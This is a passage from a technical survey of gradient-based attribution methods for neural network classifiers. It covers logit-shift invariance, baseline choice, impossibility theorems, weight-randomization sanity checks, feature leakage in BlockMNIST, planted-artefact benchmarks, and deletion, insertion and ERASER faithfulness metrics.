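Adding the same amount to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by the same factor, so the probabilities stay the same, even if the amount varies from input to input. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that this matters for explanations, because adding any function $g(x)$ to all the logits changes the gradient of each logit by $\nabla g(x)$ without changing any prediction.

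Suppose a classifier has two classes with logits $x_1$ and 0, so its predictions depend only on $x_1$. Adding $5x_2$ to both logits changes the gradient of the first logit from $(1, 0)$ to $(1, 5)$. Now $x_2$ looks five times as important as $x_1$, although it still has no effect on any prediction.

More elaborate methods do not help if they explain the same logit. At $(1, 1)$ with a zero baseline, integrated gradients also gives $(1, 5)$. These scores add up to 6, the rise in the logit, so they satisfy completeness. SmoothGrad gives $(1, 5)$ too, and under occlusion, removing $x_2$ lowers the logit by 5. Infidelity measured on this logit is zero. For this reason, Srinivas and Fleuret recommend testing explanations against changes in probability or accuracy rather than changes in logits.

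*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the problem on VGG19, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. After the alteration, heat maps computed from the logits highlighted the upper left corner of the image, whatever class the network had assigned, while those computed from the probabilities did not change.

Someone who controls a model can therefore make its logit explanations show almost anything, but ordinary training may not produce such misleading logits. Srinivas and Fleuret ask why logit gradients usually look sensible, given that the training loss depends only on the probabilities and so does not constrain $g$. They suggest that each logit acts as the logarithm of an unnormalised probability density over images of its class. Its gradient would then point towards more typical images of the class rather than towards features that distinguish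 the class from others. For example, fur could raise the logits for both "cat" and "dog" and score highly on a map for "cat" without helping the network tell the two apart.

To test this, they trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. One training method, score matching, brought the implied density closer to the real data, and another moved it further away. They then replaced the pixels with the lowest gradient scores and measured how much accuracy dropped. Gradients from the score-matched network did better than those from an ordinarily trained network, and gradients from the network with the density moved further from the data did worst.

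The score-matched network's gradients also identified the ordinary network's unimportant pixels better than the ordinary network's own gradients did, which suggests that plain gradients can be a poor guide to what their own model relies on. The evidence for the density explanation is less clear, because penalising large gradients brought a similar benefit, so the improvement may have come from smoothness. Both methods reduced the classifier's accuracy, from 78.0 per cent to 72.2 with score matching and 76.6 with the gradient penalty.

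### Do probabilities or logit differences avoid the problem?

Both do. In the two-class example, the gradients are as follows, with $p$ for the probability of the first class:

| Quantity explained | Original logits | After adding $5x_2$ to both |
|---|---|---|
| First logit | $(1, 0)$ | $(1, 5)$ |
| First logit minus second | $(1, 0)$ | $(1, 0)$ |
| Probability of first class | $(p(1-p),\ 0)$ | $(p(1-p),\ 0)$ |

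The same holds for any number of classes. The gradient of a log-probability is

$$\nabla \log p_i = \nabla f_i - \sum_j p_j \nabla f_j,$$

and because the probabilities add up to 1, an extra $\nabla g$ in every logit cancels.

However, saturation returns when we explain the network's probabilities. At $x_1 = 10$ the network is almost certain, and the probability's gradient is only 0.000045. Srinivas and Fleuret warn that when a network is this confident, noise left over from training can easily dominate the gradient of its loss. They also show that a tiny, fast ripple is enough to disturb such a gradient. Adding $0.001 \sin(10{,}000\,x)$ to the loss changes it by at most 0.001, but can change its gradient by 10. This ripple does change the model's output slightly, and averaging the gradient over a neighbourhood would remove its effect.

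The difference between two logits avoids softmax saturation but requires a comparison class. The features that distinguish a cat from a dog may not be the ones that distinguish it from a truck. Subtracting the average of all the logits also cancels $g$, but it gives implausible classes as much weight as plausible ones.

Simonyan and colleagues preferred logits because a class's logit does not depend on the other classes' scores. But an explanation of why a classifier chose one class over another has to include those scores.

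Switching from logits to probabilities does not always help. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that Grad-CAM and related methods tended to do better on probabilities, while methods that integrate gradients did better on logits. Results for plain gradient methods differed widely between the two.

### Baselines and the path to them

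Integrated gradients gives a score of zero to any feature that equals its baseline value, however much the model relies on it. With a black baseline, the black parts of a killer whale get a score of zero for the prediction "killer whale".

Sturmfels and colleagues give the example of a model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient's reading is 0, which would be fatal, a baseline of all zeros gives blood sugar a score of zero. The score is correct as a comparison with another patient whose blood sugar is 0, but useless to a doctor who wants to know why this patient is at high risk.

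Other baselines avoid this blind spot, but each has a drawback:

| Baseline for an image | Drawback |
|---|---|
| The most distant permitted value for each pixel | Still contains much information about the original image, so it doesn't represent absence |
| A blurred copy | Pixels that resemble their neighbours may get too little credit |
| Random noise | Some pixels match the baseline by chance and get almost no credit |
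| Many training images, averaging the scores | Needs more samples for the scores to settle |

The last of these, called expected gradients, still depends on which images we average over. For the product $x_1 x_2$ at $(1, 1)$, weighting the baselines $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 0)$ equally gives $(1/4, 3/4)$, halfway between the scores from each baseline alone.

Integrated gradients has a separate problem with the path from the baseline to the input. The path passes through half-faded photographs, which are unlike anything in the training data, yet the model's gradients on them determine the scores. Suppose every pixel in the real images is either black (0) or white (1). The models $x_1 x_2$ and $x_1^2 x_2$ then give the same output on every real image. At $(1, 1)$ with a black baseline, integrated gradients gives $(1/2, 1/2)$ for the first and $(2/3, 1/3)$ for the second. The scores differ only because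 the models behave differently on grey images, which never occur in the real data.

The shape of the path matters too. For $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1, 3)$ with a zero baseline, the straight-line path gives all the credit to $x_1$ because it is the smaller feature along the whole path. The Shapley value, which changes one feature at a time, gives each feature half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

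*Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) replaces the straight line with a path that depends on the model and changes the least important features first. In the paper's flower pot example, the map had less noise outside the pot. Sarpong and Commey note a drawback of this method, that two features with identical roles can get different scores.

The mathematical arguments for the straight-line path do not settle which baseline to compare the input with. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that integrated gradients is the only path method that always treats identical features alike. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and proves uniqueness from other sets of axioms. But completeness holds for any baseline, so the user still has to choose one.

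Sarpong and Commey regard dependence on the baseline as a failure only if researchers fail to report their baseline or if they present the result as the only correct attribution. Reporting the baseline makes the scores interpretable, but the doctor in the blood sugar example would still need a different baseline.

### What integrated gradients and SHAP cannot reveal

Integrated gradients avoids saturation by accounting for the model's behaviour far from the input. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this makes its scores unreliable for questions about behaviour near the input.

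A model with one feature is enough to see why. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, completeness forces the score to be $f(1) - f(0)$. Consider two models:

- Model A is $f(x) = x$.
- Model B is $f(x) = 3x$ up to $x = 0.5$ and $f(x) = 2 - x$ after that.

Both models' outputs rise from 0 to 1 overall, so the feature's score is 1 in each, even though at the input model A's output is rising and model B's is falling. If the output were a loan applicant's chance of approval, raising the feature slightly would help the applicant under model A and hurt them under model B, and the applicant could not tell from the score which model the bank was using.

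The general theorem has three conditions:

- The method is complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model simply adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. Integrated gradients and SHAP both qualify.
- The baseline, or at least part of it if there are several baseline inputs, lies outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about.
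- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that neighbourhood with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

Under these conditions, every combination of score and local behaviour occurs in some model. In the worst case, a rule that uses the score to decide whether a model behaves in a certain way detects that behaviour no more often than it raises a false alarm, so it is no better than guessing.

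So a positive score does not show that raising the feature raises the output, nor does a zero score show that the model ignores the feature. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of cancer trials that concluded that eligibility criteria with Shapley values close to zero had no effect on survival. The theorem means that the Shapley values alone cannot support this conclusion, though it does not prove the conclusion false.

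The result is more troubling than Han and colleagues' "no free lunch" theorem because here the failure occurs near the input being explained.

Plain gradients are neither complete nor dependent on a baseline, so the theorem does not cover them. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can show whether a model responds to a feature, for small enough changes. As printed, their result lets us choose the size of the change before we know the model. That cannot work for every network, because a network could be flat over the first half of the change and steep over the second. Limiting the curvature to at most $L$ solves this. Then, for any step $\delta$ up to $\epsilon/(2L)$, the gradient always distinguishes a feature that can change the output by more than $\epsilon\delta$ from one that can change it by at most $\epsilon\delta/2$.

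### Is the worst case typical?

The theorem describes only the worst case, but Bilodeau and colleagues give two kinds of evidence that the problem is not rare in trained networks.

The first is a calculation for the models $f(x) = ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. They state that at $x = 1$, the score and the slope have opposite signs between 25 and 50 per cent of the time. For $n = 2$, with baselines of 0.8 and −0.8 used equally often, this happens about 31 per cent of the time. But the result requires baseline values that average zero, a condition missing from the printed statement. With a single baseline of 0.8, the signs differ only about 2 per cent of the time. Opposite signs can therefore be much less likely with a baseline close to the input than with one far away.

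The second is an experiment in which the researchers trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets and explained 20 test inputs for each. They then varied one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range, and checked whether raising the feature increased the output and whether the output responded to it unusually strongly.

Integrated gradients and SHAP performed about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular tasks, but no better than guessing on others. On images, all the methods were close to guessing. The image results are hard to apply to ordinary saliency maps because each feature was a single pixel. A small change to one pixel hardly affects a classifier, and users generally look at regions.

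### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues also offer a positive result. A user who can state the question precisely can often answer it by running the model on altered inputs. Suppose the output cannot change by more than $K$ per unit of a feature, and the user wants to detect any change of at least $\epsilon$ within a distance $\delta$. The test runs the model at $n$ random points in that range and looks for a difference. It never raises a false alarm, and they give its chance of detecting a real dependence as

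$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\epsilon}{K\delta}\right)^n.$$

With $K = 1$, $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, each query has a 40 per cent chance of success, so five queries detect the dependence 92 per cent of the time. If the output reaches $\epsilon$ only at the edge of the range, the chance per query halves, and it takes about ten queries to do nearly as well.

The number of model runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten pixels that might contain a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000 runs. That is practical for a single audit question, but not for mapping every group of pixels in an image.

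Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility theorem covers complete and linear attribution methods applied to rich classes of models. If the model is known to be linear, for example, the scores do reveal its behaviour. Sarpong and Commey describe the result too broadly, as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

### Correlated features and causal claims

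Sarpong and Commey's taxonomy, published in July 2026, lists eight ways in which attributions fail, including saturation, shattering and the choice of baseline. Two others, correlated features and causal misreading, do not depend on how the gradient is computed. The taxonomy does not list logit shifts, although the accompanying checklist has an item for stating whether researchers explained a logit, a probability or something else.

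Suppose two features always have the same value in real data. The models $f = x_1$ and $f = x_2$ then make the same predictions, but their gradients are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. Both gradients are correct. A user who trains the model twice might get $f = x_1$ once and $f = x_2$ the next time, and could easily mistake the difference in gradients for a fault in the explanation.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves, with a computer-checked proof, that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete. The proof mainly assumes that equally good models can rely on different features. In the example, a single ranking used for both models must either be wrong about one of them or leave the order of $x_1$ and $x_2$ undecided. Stability here means that the ranking stays the same across trained models, not across similar inputs. The theorem therefore does not rule out a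 faithful explanation of one model, but it limits what we can infer about the data from that explanation.

Causal misreading happens when someone mistakes an explanation of the model for an explanation of the world. A model that predicts rain from a barometer reading will have a large gradient for the reading, and that gradient may be perfectly faithful to the model. But moving the needle by hand would change the forecast but not the weather. Sarpong and Commey found similar causal claims in published applied papers, and argue that they need a separate causal model as well as an attribution.

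## Do gradient explanations pass tests where the right answer is known?

Nobody can check an ordinary classifier's attributions against the truth, because nobody knows exactly which features the classifier relies on. Researchers have therefore built tests where they know part of the answer in advance. In some, they destroy what a model has learned, which should change its explanations. In others, they design the data so that a model either must use a certain feature or gains nothing from using it.

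### Scrambling the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) explained a trained network's prediction for an image, replaced the top layer's weights with random numbers, and explained the prediction for the same image again. They continued down through the network until no trained weights remained, which took 17 steps on Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They also randomized single layers while leaving the rest intact.

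If a method returns the same map for a trained network and for the same network with scrambled weights, the map cannot show what the network learned, so a developer could not use it to find a fault in the weights. Adebayo and colleagues compare such methods to an edge detector, which traces the outlines of objects without using any model. Its output looks much like some saliency maps, and people may find it convincing because the outlined object is usually what the classifier should be using.

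The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed the test. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed, however much of the network was randomized.

For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the rank correlation between the old and new scores fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. But when the researchers took absolute values first, the correlation stayed high, and the outline of a bird was still visible after they had randomized several blocks. Both methods multiply by the input, so part of the image appears in the explanation whatever the gradient is.

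Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels, which can only be memorised, until the networks fitted more than 95 per cent of the training examples. The gradient and SmoothGrad maps differed substantially from those of normally trained networks. Guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of the digit. With gradient times input and integrated gradients, many signs changed but the digit remained visible. The researchers warn that an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation.

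### Why guided backpropagation redraws the image

*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) proved that guided backpropagation approximately reproduces the input image in a simple convolutional network with random weights.

Take one small patch $y$ of the image and many random filters $w_i$. A filter is active if $w_i \cdot y > 0$. If $v_i$ is the weight connecting filter $i$ to the class we are explaining, the gradient for this patch is

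$$\sum_{i:\ w_i \cdot y > 0} v_i\,w_i.$$

About half of the random weights $v_i$ are negative, so the terms in the gradient largely cancel and leave noise. Guided backpropagation keeps only the active filters with positive weights. Every active filter points at least partly in the direction of the patch $y$, and the filters' other components are random and average out, so the sum points in the direction of $y$. Explaining a different class changes which filters remain but not their average, so the map stays the same.

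A network of ordinary size is enough for this. Nie and colleagues estimate that bringing the error below 0.1 takes at most about a thousand filters, if each filter covers 3 by 3 pixels in three colours.

The argument extends to deeper random networks, but it does not apply directly to trained ones, whose filters are not random. Still, a trained VGG-16 network showed the same behaviour. For a picture of a tabby cat, changing the class being explained greatly changed the gradient map but barely changed the guided backpropagation map.

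### Methods that lose track of the class

Several other methods that change the rules of the backward pass fail for a different reason: their explanations don't depend on the later layers. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) tested eight such methods and found that DeepLIFT was the only exception.

One common version of layer-wise relevance propagation passes back only positive contributions. Each layer then multiplies the scores by a matrix with no negative entries. Sixt and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, which sends every starting vector in the same direction. A small example shows how quickly this can happen:

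$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^3\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.504 \\ 0.496 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^3\begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.496 \\ 0.504 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The two starting vectors stand for two different classes, but after three layers their explanations are almost identical. On VGG-16, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same picture were practically the same. Researchers had already used this version of the method to locate evidence of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans.

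The plain gradient avoids the problem because its matrices contain negative entries, which can keep the directions from converging. DeepLIFT lets positive and negative contributions influence each other, and when Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing, its explanations converged too, as their theory predicted.

### When a faithful map should stay the same

Yet a map can change little when the network's weights are scrambled even if the method is sound. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an MNIST image contains nothing but a digit, so a correct map for a trained network highlights the digit, and a map for a random network may do the same. The similarity then comes from the task.

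They therefore designed tasks in which the trained network should rely on a different part of the image. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each MNIST image, and trained one network to identify the addition and another to identify the digit. In another, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. In the examples they show, the gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object, and their maps clearly differed from those of a random network.

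This evidence is only a few displayed maps, but it suggests that guided backpropagation does not always just redraw the image. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that these methods show which input information the network used in its decision, and do not score the inputs. If so, the findings may be compatible, because guided backpropagation could correctly leave out a baboon that the network ignores but fail to show whether the espresso counted for or against a particular class.

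The order in which layers are scrambled also matters. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) show in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that scrambling from the top layer down leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a pixel, no weights above them can make the output depend on it, so a faithful map must give that pixel a score of zero both before and after the layers above are scrambled.

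Strongly active units also tend to keep their influence when weights are randomized. Binder and colleagues prove this for a group of units at least ten times as active as another group of the same size. When the stronger group's contribution to a randomly weighted unit is positive, the weaker group's contribution has at most about a 3 per cent chance of exceeding it. In networks with skip connections, which let signals bypass a layer, randomizing one layer's weights may hardly matter. When Binder and colleagues did this to a ResNet-34, the logits before and after remained clearly correlated, so we should expect the explanations to remain similar too.

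### Noise passes the test

A method can also pass without providing any information. Adebayo and colleagues partly relied on the structural similarity index, which compares two images patch by patch. One of its factors, for patches $A$ and $B$ with variances $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{AB}$, is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C},$$

where $C$ is a small constant. If the maps are independent random noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the index. Random maps therefore get an almost perfect result. Binder and colleagues conclude that the test favours noisy methods, including the plain gradient of a deep ReLU network.

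Scrambling a network's weights may itself add noise. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) tested several methods that leave the backward pass unmodified, and scrambling changed the explanations from all of them. The paper suggests that random weights may make the network's function less smooth and its gradients noisier.

Binder and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet photographs to compare the scrambling test with one that blurs the regions an explanation ranks highest and measures the effect on the prediction. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation did much better on the blurring test than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. But guided backpropagation did worse than all three on the scrambling test. Some of the researchers helped develop layer-wise relevance propagation and so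 had an interest in the outcome, but their argument about noise holds regardless. The team recommends using scrambling only to check whether the weights affect the explanation at all, not to rank the methods that pass.

In 2019, Yeh and colleagues scrambled only the last layer of a ResNet-50 and computed the rank correlation between each explanation before and after the scrambling.

| Explanation | Correlation with signs | Correlation of absolute values |
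|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.10 | 0.62 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.18 | 0.61 |
| Integrated gradients, smoothed | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| Optimum for square removal | 0.13 | 0.28 |

When the signs are kept, all five explanations pass. With absolute values, only the one optimised for square removal changes greatly when the network is scrambled, which Yeh and colleagues take as support for their view that low infidelity means a faithful explanation. But this explanation also had the highest max-sensitivity of all those they tested on ImageNet, so small changes to the image altered it a lot even when the network stayed the same. This instability may explain some of its low correlation. One could measure how much by explaining the unscrambled network on slightly noisy copies of the images and computing the same correlation.

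Changing a failing method can also make it pass. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) compares the gradients of all the class logits and sets some scores to zero, which makes gradient times input and layer-wise relevance propagation pass. The change may make the explanations more faithful because it takes the competing classes into account, but the paper claims only that it possibly improves the maps.

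Some researchers still conclude too much from a pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) scrambled an image classifier built from transformer layers and found little similarity between its explanation maps before and after scrambling. The paper concludes that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees", but random noise would have produced equally low similarity.

### Credit for a digit that isn't there

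Planting a feature allows a stricter test, because we then know where the high scores should be, not just that the scores should change. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) introduced BlockMNIST, a dataset of images made of two blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a pattern of lines that is the same for both classes. The digit is on top in half of the images.

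Networks trained on these images were 99.99 per cent accurate, and blanking out the pattern almost never changed the predicted class. The gradient should therefore have highlighted only the digit. But it highlighted both blocks for an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 and a small fully connected network.

Shah and colleagues suspected that the pattern received credit because other images had a digit in that position. To test this, they trained new networks on images where the digit was always on top, and the gradient then highlighted only the digit. These networks had learned to rely on the digit's position, since their accuracy fell to about 55 per cent when the digit was at the bottom. Shah and colleagues call the misplaced credit "feature leakage".

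A simplified version of the data shows how leakage arises. Each example has ten features. One of the first five, chosen at random, is $+1$ or $-1$ depending on the class, and all the others are zero. The model

$$f(x) = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5$$

classifies every example correctly, but its gradient is 1 for all five features, even though only one of them carries the signal in any given example. Shah and colleagues proved that a one-hidden-layer network of unlimited width can behave in this way. They constructed a classifier that separates the classes by the widest possible margin, which is the type that training arrives at if it converges. Its gradient is equally large on every block that could contain the signal and zero on blocks that never do. Trained networks with 10,000 hidden units gave the same result.

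The gradient is correct about this model, because raising any of the five features would raise the output. It misleads only users who think it shows which feature determined the output for this example. Shah and colleagues accept that the behaviour seems natural in hindsight, but point out that people usually use attributions to find out what mattered in a particular image.

In the simplified data, gradient times input solves the problem because the empty features are zero. On BlockMNIST the other block is not empty, and integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation and occlusion all highlighted it too. The occlusion result raises doubt about the "right answer" because occlusion measures changes in the output directly. Its scores suggest that covering parts of the pattern in that block changed the output, though not enough to change the class.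 Highlighting the pattern may therefore be partly correct if the user wants to explain the logit.

### Why adversarial training removes the leakage

For adversarially trained networks, the gradient highlighted the digit and suppressed the pattern. The simplified data suggest a reason. Suppose an attacker may change each feature by 0.35. In an example where $x_1 = 1$, lowering all five features reduces the sum from 1 to $-0.75$, so the model gets the class wrong. A model that ignores values between $-0.5$ and $0.5$ is safer:

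$$g(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{5} \big[\text{ReLU}(x_j - 0.5) - \text{ReLU}(-x_j - 0.5)\big].$$

The same attack reduces the robust model's output only from 0.5 to 0.15, so the model still predicts the correct class. Its gradient is 1 for the feature that carries the signal and zero for the empty ones. Protecting the model from attacks on the empty features also removes those features from the explanation. Shah and colleagues trained a network to withstand changes of exactly this size, and its gradient clearly highlighted the signal.

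### From planted digits to photographs

Ordinary photographs have no planted answer, so Shah and colleagues developed a measure called DiffROAR, which trains new networks on parts of the images. They ranked each image's pixels by the size of the gradient and kept only the top $k$ per cent, setting the rest to zero. They trained one new network on these images and another on images that kept only the bottom $k$ per cent. Then

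$$\text{DiffROAR}(k) = \text{accuracy}_{\text{top } k} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{bottom } k}.$$

A random ranking scores zero on average. A positive score means the pixels with large gradients contain more usable information about the class than those with small gradients.

The results for ordinary networks varied by dataset. The score was positive for a fully connected network on photographs of house numbers and close to zero for one on Fashion-MNIST. For ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, it was negative whenever $k$ was below about 40 per cent, so the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful than those with the largest. Adversarially trained networks had positive scores on all four datasets.

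DiffROAR is less direct than BlockMNIST because it tests new networks, rather than the original, on the altered images. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes the new networks learn to use the same features as the original. They also note that DiffROAR fails on redundant data. If every feature alone reveals the class, any selection of pixels works equally well, and even a perfect explanation scores zero.

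### Forcing a model to use an artefact

Planting a feature in the data does not establish the correct explanation if a model can predict well without that feature. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, trained models for which the relative importance of features was known in advance, and found that some methods were more likely than others to credit unimportant features. But Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, showed how such designs can go wrong. They examined an earlier dataset of dogs and birds in which the background always matched the class. The dataset's creators had treated the background as the correct explanation, but a model trained on these images could also reach high accuracy from the animals alone.

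To rule this out, Zhou and colleagues made sure that only an artefact they added could predict the label. They took photographs of two similar bird species, assigned the labels at random, and added an artefact, such as a watermark, blur or change of hue, to every image with a positive label. A model that ignores the artefact should be right about half the time, so a model with 95 per cent accuracy must be using it.

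They trained 100 ResNet-34 networks in this way, and 70 per cent exceeded 95 per cent accuracy. For these, they calculated the share of the total absolute score that fell inside the altered region. That share should have been close to 100 per cent, but none of the five methods tested, including the gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, consistently came close. SHAP did best. When the artefact covered 40 per cent of the image, SHAP gave it 69 per cent of the score on average, compared with 40 per cent for a random map.

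This measure penalizes methods that give every pixel a small score. Suppose a watermark covers 500 of an image's 50,176 pixels, and the gradient is 1 at each watermark pixel and 0.01 everywhere else. The watermark then receives only about half of the total, although a user looking at the map would see it immediately. High accuracy proves that the model uses the watermark, but not that the other pixels have no effect on its output.

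Zhou and colleagues also corrected a mistake in how earlier benchmarks defined the region an explanation should highlight. If positive images have a watermark at the top and negative ones at the bottom, a model may classify an image as negative because the top edge has no watermark. An explanation that highlights the empty top edge is then correct. Zhou and colleagues therefore count both edges as part of the altered region.

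### The data's answer and the model's answer

More recent benchmarks still need to show that the model relies on the features they plant. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places circles, squares and triangles on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books and trains networks to recognise the shapes. Many of the shapes are very small, to challenge methods that produce coarse maps. The backgrounds do not predict the shape, so the benchmark counts any attribution to the background as an error. BlockMNIST is a reason for caution about this rule, because a background that carries no information about the class can still affect the logit.

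*AGOP-IxG* (2026) generates tables with 20 features. In its linear dataset, only five features affect the class, and the correct scores come from the formula that produced the labels. The network it explains is 92.1 per cent accurate on this dataset. Some of the network's errors may come from noise in the labels, but wherever it has learned a rule different from the formula, a faithful explanation would differ from the correct scores and be rated lower.

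*XAI-Units* (2025) makes this objection to synthetic benchmarks in general, because nothing guarantees that an imperfect model follows the rule behind its data. It recommends testing explanations on handmade models whose behaviour is known exactly. But these models may lack properties that cause trouble in trained networks, such as shattered gradients, so a method could pass the test and still fail on a real classifier. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) defines the correct scores for images, time series and tables by intervening on the features. As with infidelity, the right answer probably depends on which interventions the researchers choose.

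### Artefacts nobody has thought of

Developers often use attributions to look for artefacts they do not know about. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a cancer centre that stamps the date on its X-rays. A model may learn that the stamp predicts cancer, because the centre sees more cancer patients than a general hospital does. Developers who already suspect the stamp can add or remove it and compare the predictions.

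A planted test is therefore only a proxy for the real task, and it is a better proxy the more closely the planted artefact resembles the unknown one. In the bird experiments, the methods detected some artefacts better than others, so a method that finds a watermark may still miss a change of hue across the whole image.

People also have to notice what a map shows. Shah and colleagues cite a study in which participants failed to identify defective models from attributions and relied mainly on the models' predictions. A model that exploits a date stamp would be especially hard to catch from its predictions, because they look excellent on any data that contains the stamp.

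## What do tests that remove the important features show?

Planting a feature means training a new model, so researchers cannot use this method to check explanations of a model already in use. For existing models, they usually remove the features an explanation ranks highest and measure how far the output falls. This is easy to do, but the result depends heavily on what replaces the removed features.

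### Deletion and insertion curves

The usual form of the test comes from *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018), which also introduced the masking method of that name. Petsiuk and colleagues wanted a test that needs no human judgement. If a classifier recognises a car partly by the road beneath it, comparing the explanation with a box someone drew around the car would penalise the explanation for correctly highlighting the road.

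The deletion test has three steps:

1. Rank the pixels by their attribution scores.
2. Starting with the highest-ranked, replace the pixels with a constant colour, a few at a time, and record the probability of the predicted class after each step.
3. Plot the probability against the share of pixels removed, and measure the area under the curve.

A small area is good because it means the probability fell early. The insertion test starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a large area is good.

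Suppose an explanation ranks four features in the order A, B, C, D. The outputs below are invented, and both tests use the same replacement value.

| Step | Deletion: features left | Output | Insertion: features present | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A, B, C, D | 0.9 | none | 0.1 |
| 1 | B, C, D | 0.5 | A | 0.4 |
| 2 | C, D | 0.2 | A, B | 0.8 |
| 3 | D | 0.1 | A, B, C | 0.9 |
| 4 | none | 0.1 | A, B, C, D | 0.9 |

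Each step covers a quarter of the horizontal axis. Joining the points with straight lines gives a deletion area of $(0.7 + 0.35 + 0.15 + 0.1)/4 = 0.325$ and an insertion area of $(0.25 + 0.6 + 0.85 + 0.9)/4 = 0.65$. Reversing the ranking to D, C, B, A would swap the two areas, because deleting features in one order produces the same partial inputs as inserting them in the opposite order.

In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) show that the insertion and deletion curves are equivalent if both use the same replacement value. Their deletion curve removes the lowest-ranked features first, so it passes through the same partial inputs as insertion. But the deletion test of Petsiuk and colleagues removes the highest-ranked features first, so it can disagree with insertion.

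Petsiuk and colleagues also used different replacements for the two tests. When pixels are restored onto a plain background, the outline of the restored region can mislead the classifier, which might mistake an oval patch for a balloon. They restored pixels onto a blurred image instead to avoid such sharp edges. For deletion they kept the constant colour, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

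According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), sharper maps also tend to do better on deletion, and more spread-out maps on insertion. This helps explain why RISE did best on insertion while the paper's own method, HSIC, did best on deletion. The paper treats deletion as the better test because its early steps stay close to the original image, whereas insertion starts far from it.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

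The corresponding measures for text come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets. Let $m(x)$ be the probability of the predicted class for a text $x$, and let $r$ be the words an explanation selects. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r),$$

where $x \setminus r$ is the text without those words. Suppose a model gives a film review a 0.90 probability of being positive. If the probability is 0.40 without the word "brilliant" and 0.85 for "brilliant" alone, comprehensiveness is 0.50 and sufficiency is 0.05. High comprehensiveness is good, but so is low sufficiency, despite the name.

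When an explanation scores every word, DeYoung and colleagues select the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words and average the results. The gradient had higher comprehensiveness than a random ranking on all seven datasets (0.142 against 0.058 on film reviews, for example), but better sufficiency on only four. LIME had higher comprehensiveness than the gradient on six datasets, possibly in part because LIME, like the comprehensiveness test, removes words and observes how the output changes.

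Researchers now apply removal tests to large language models too, as in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026).

### Missing evidence or a strange input?

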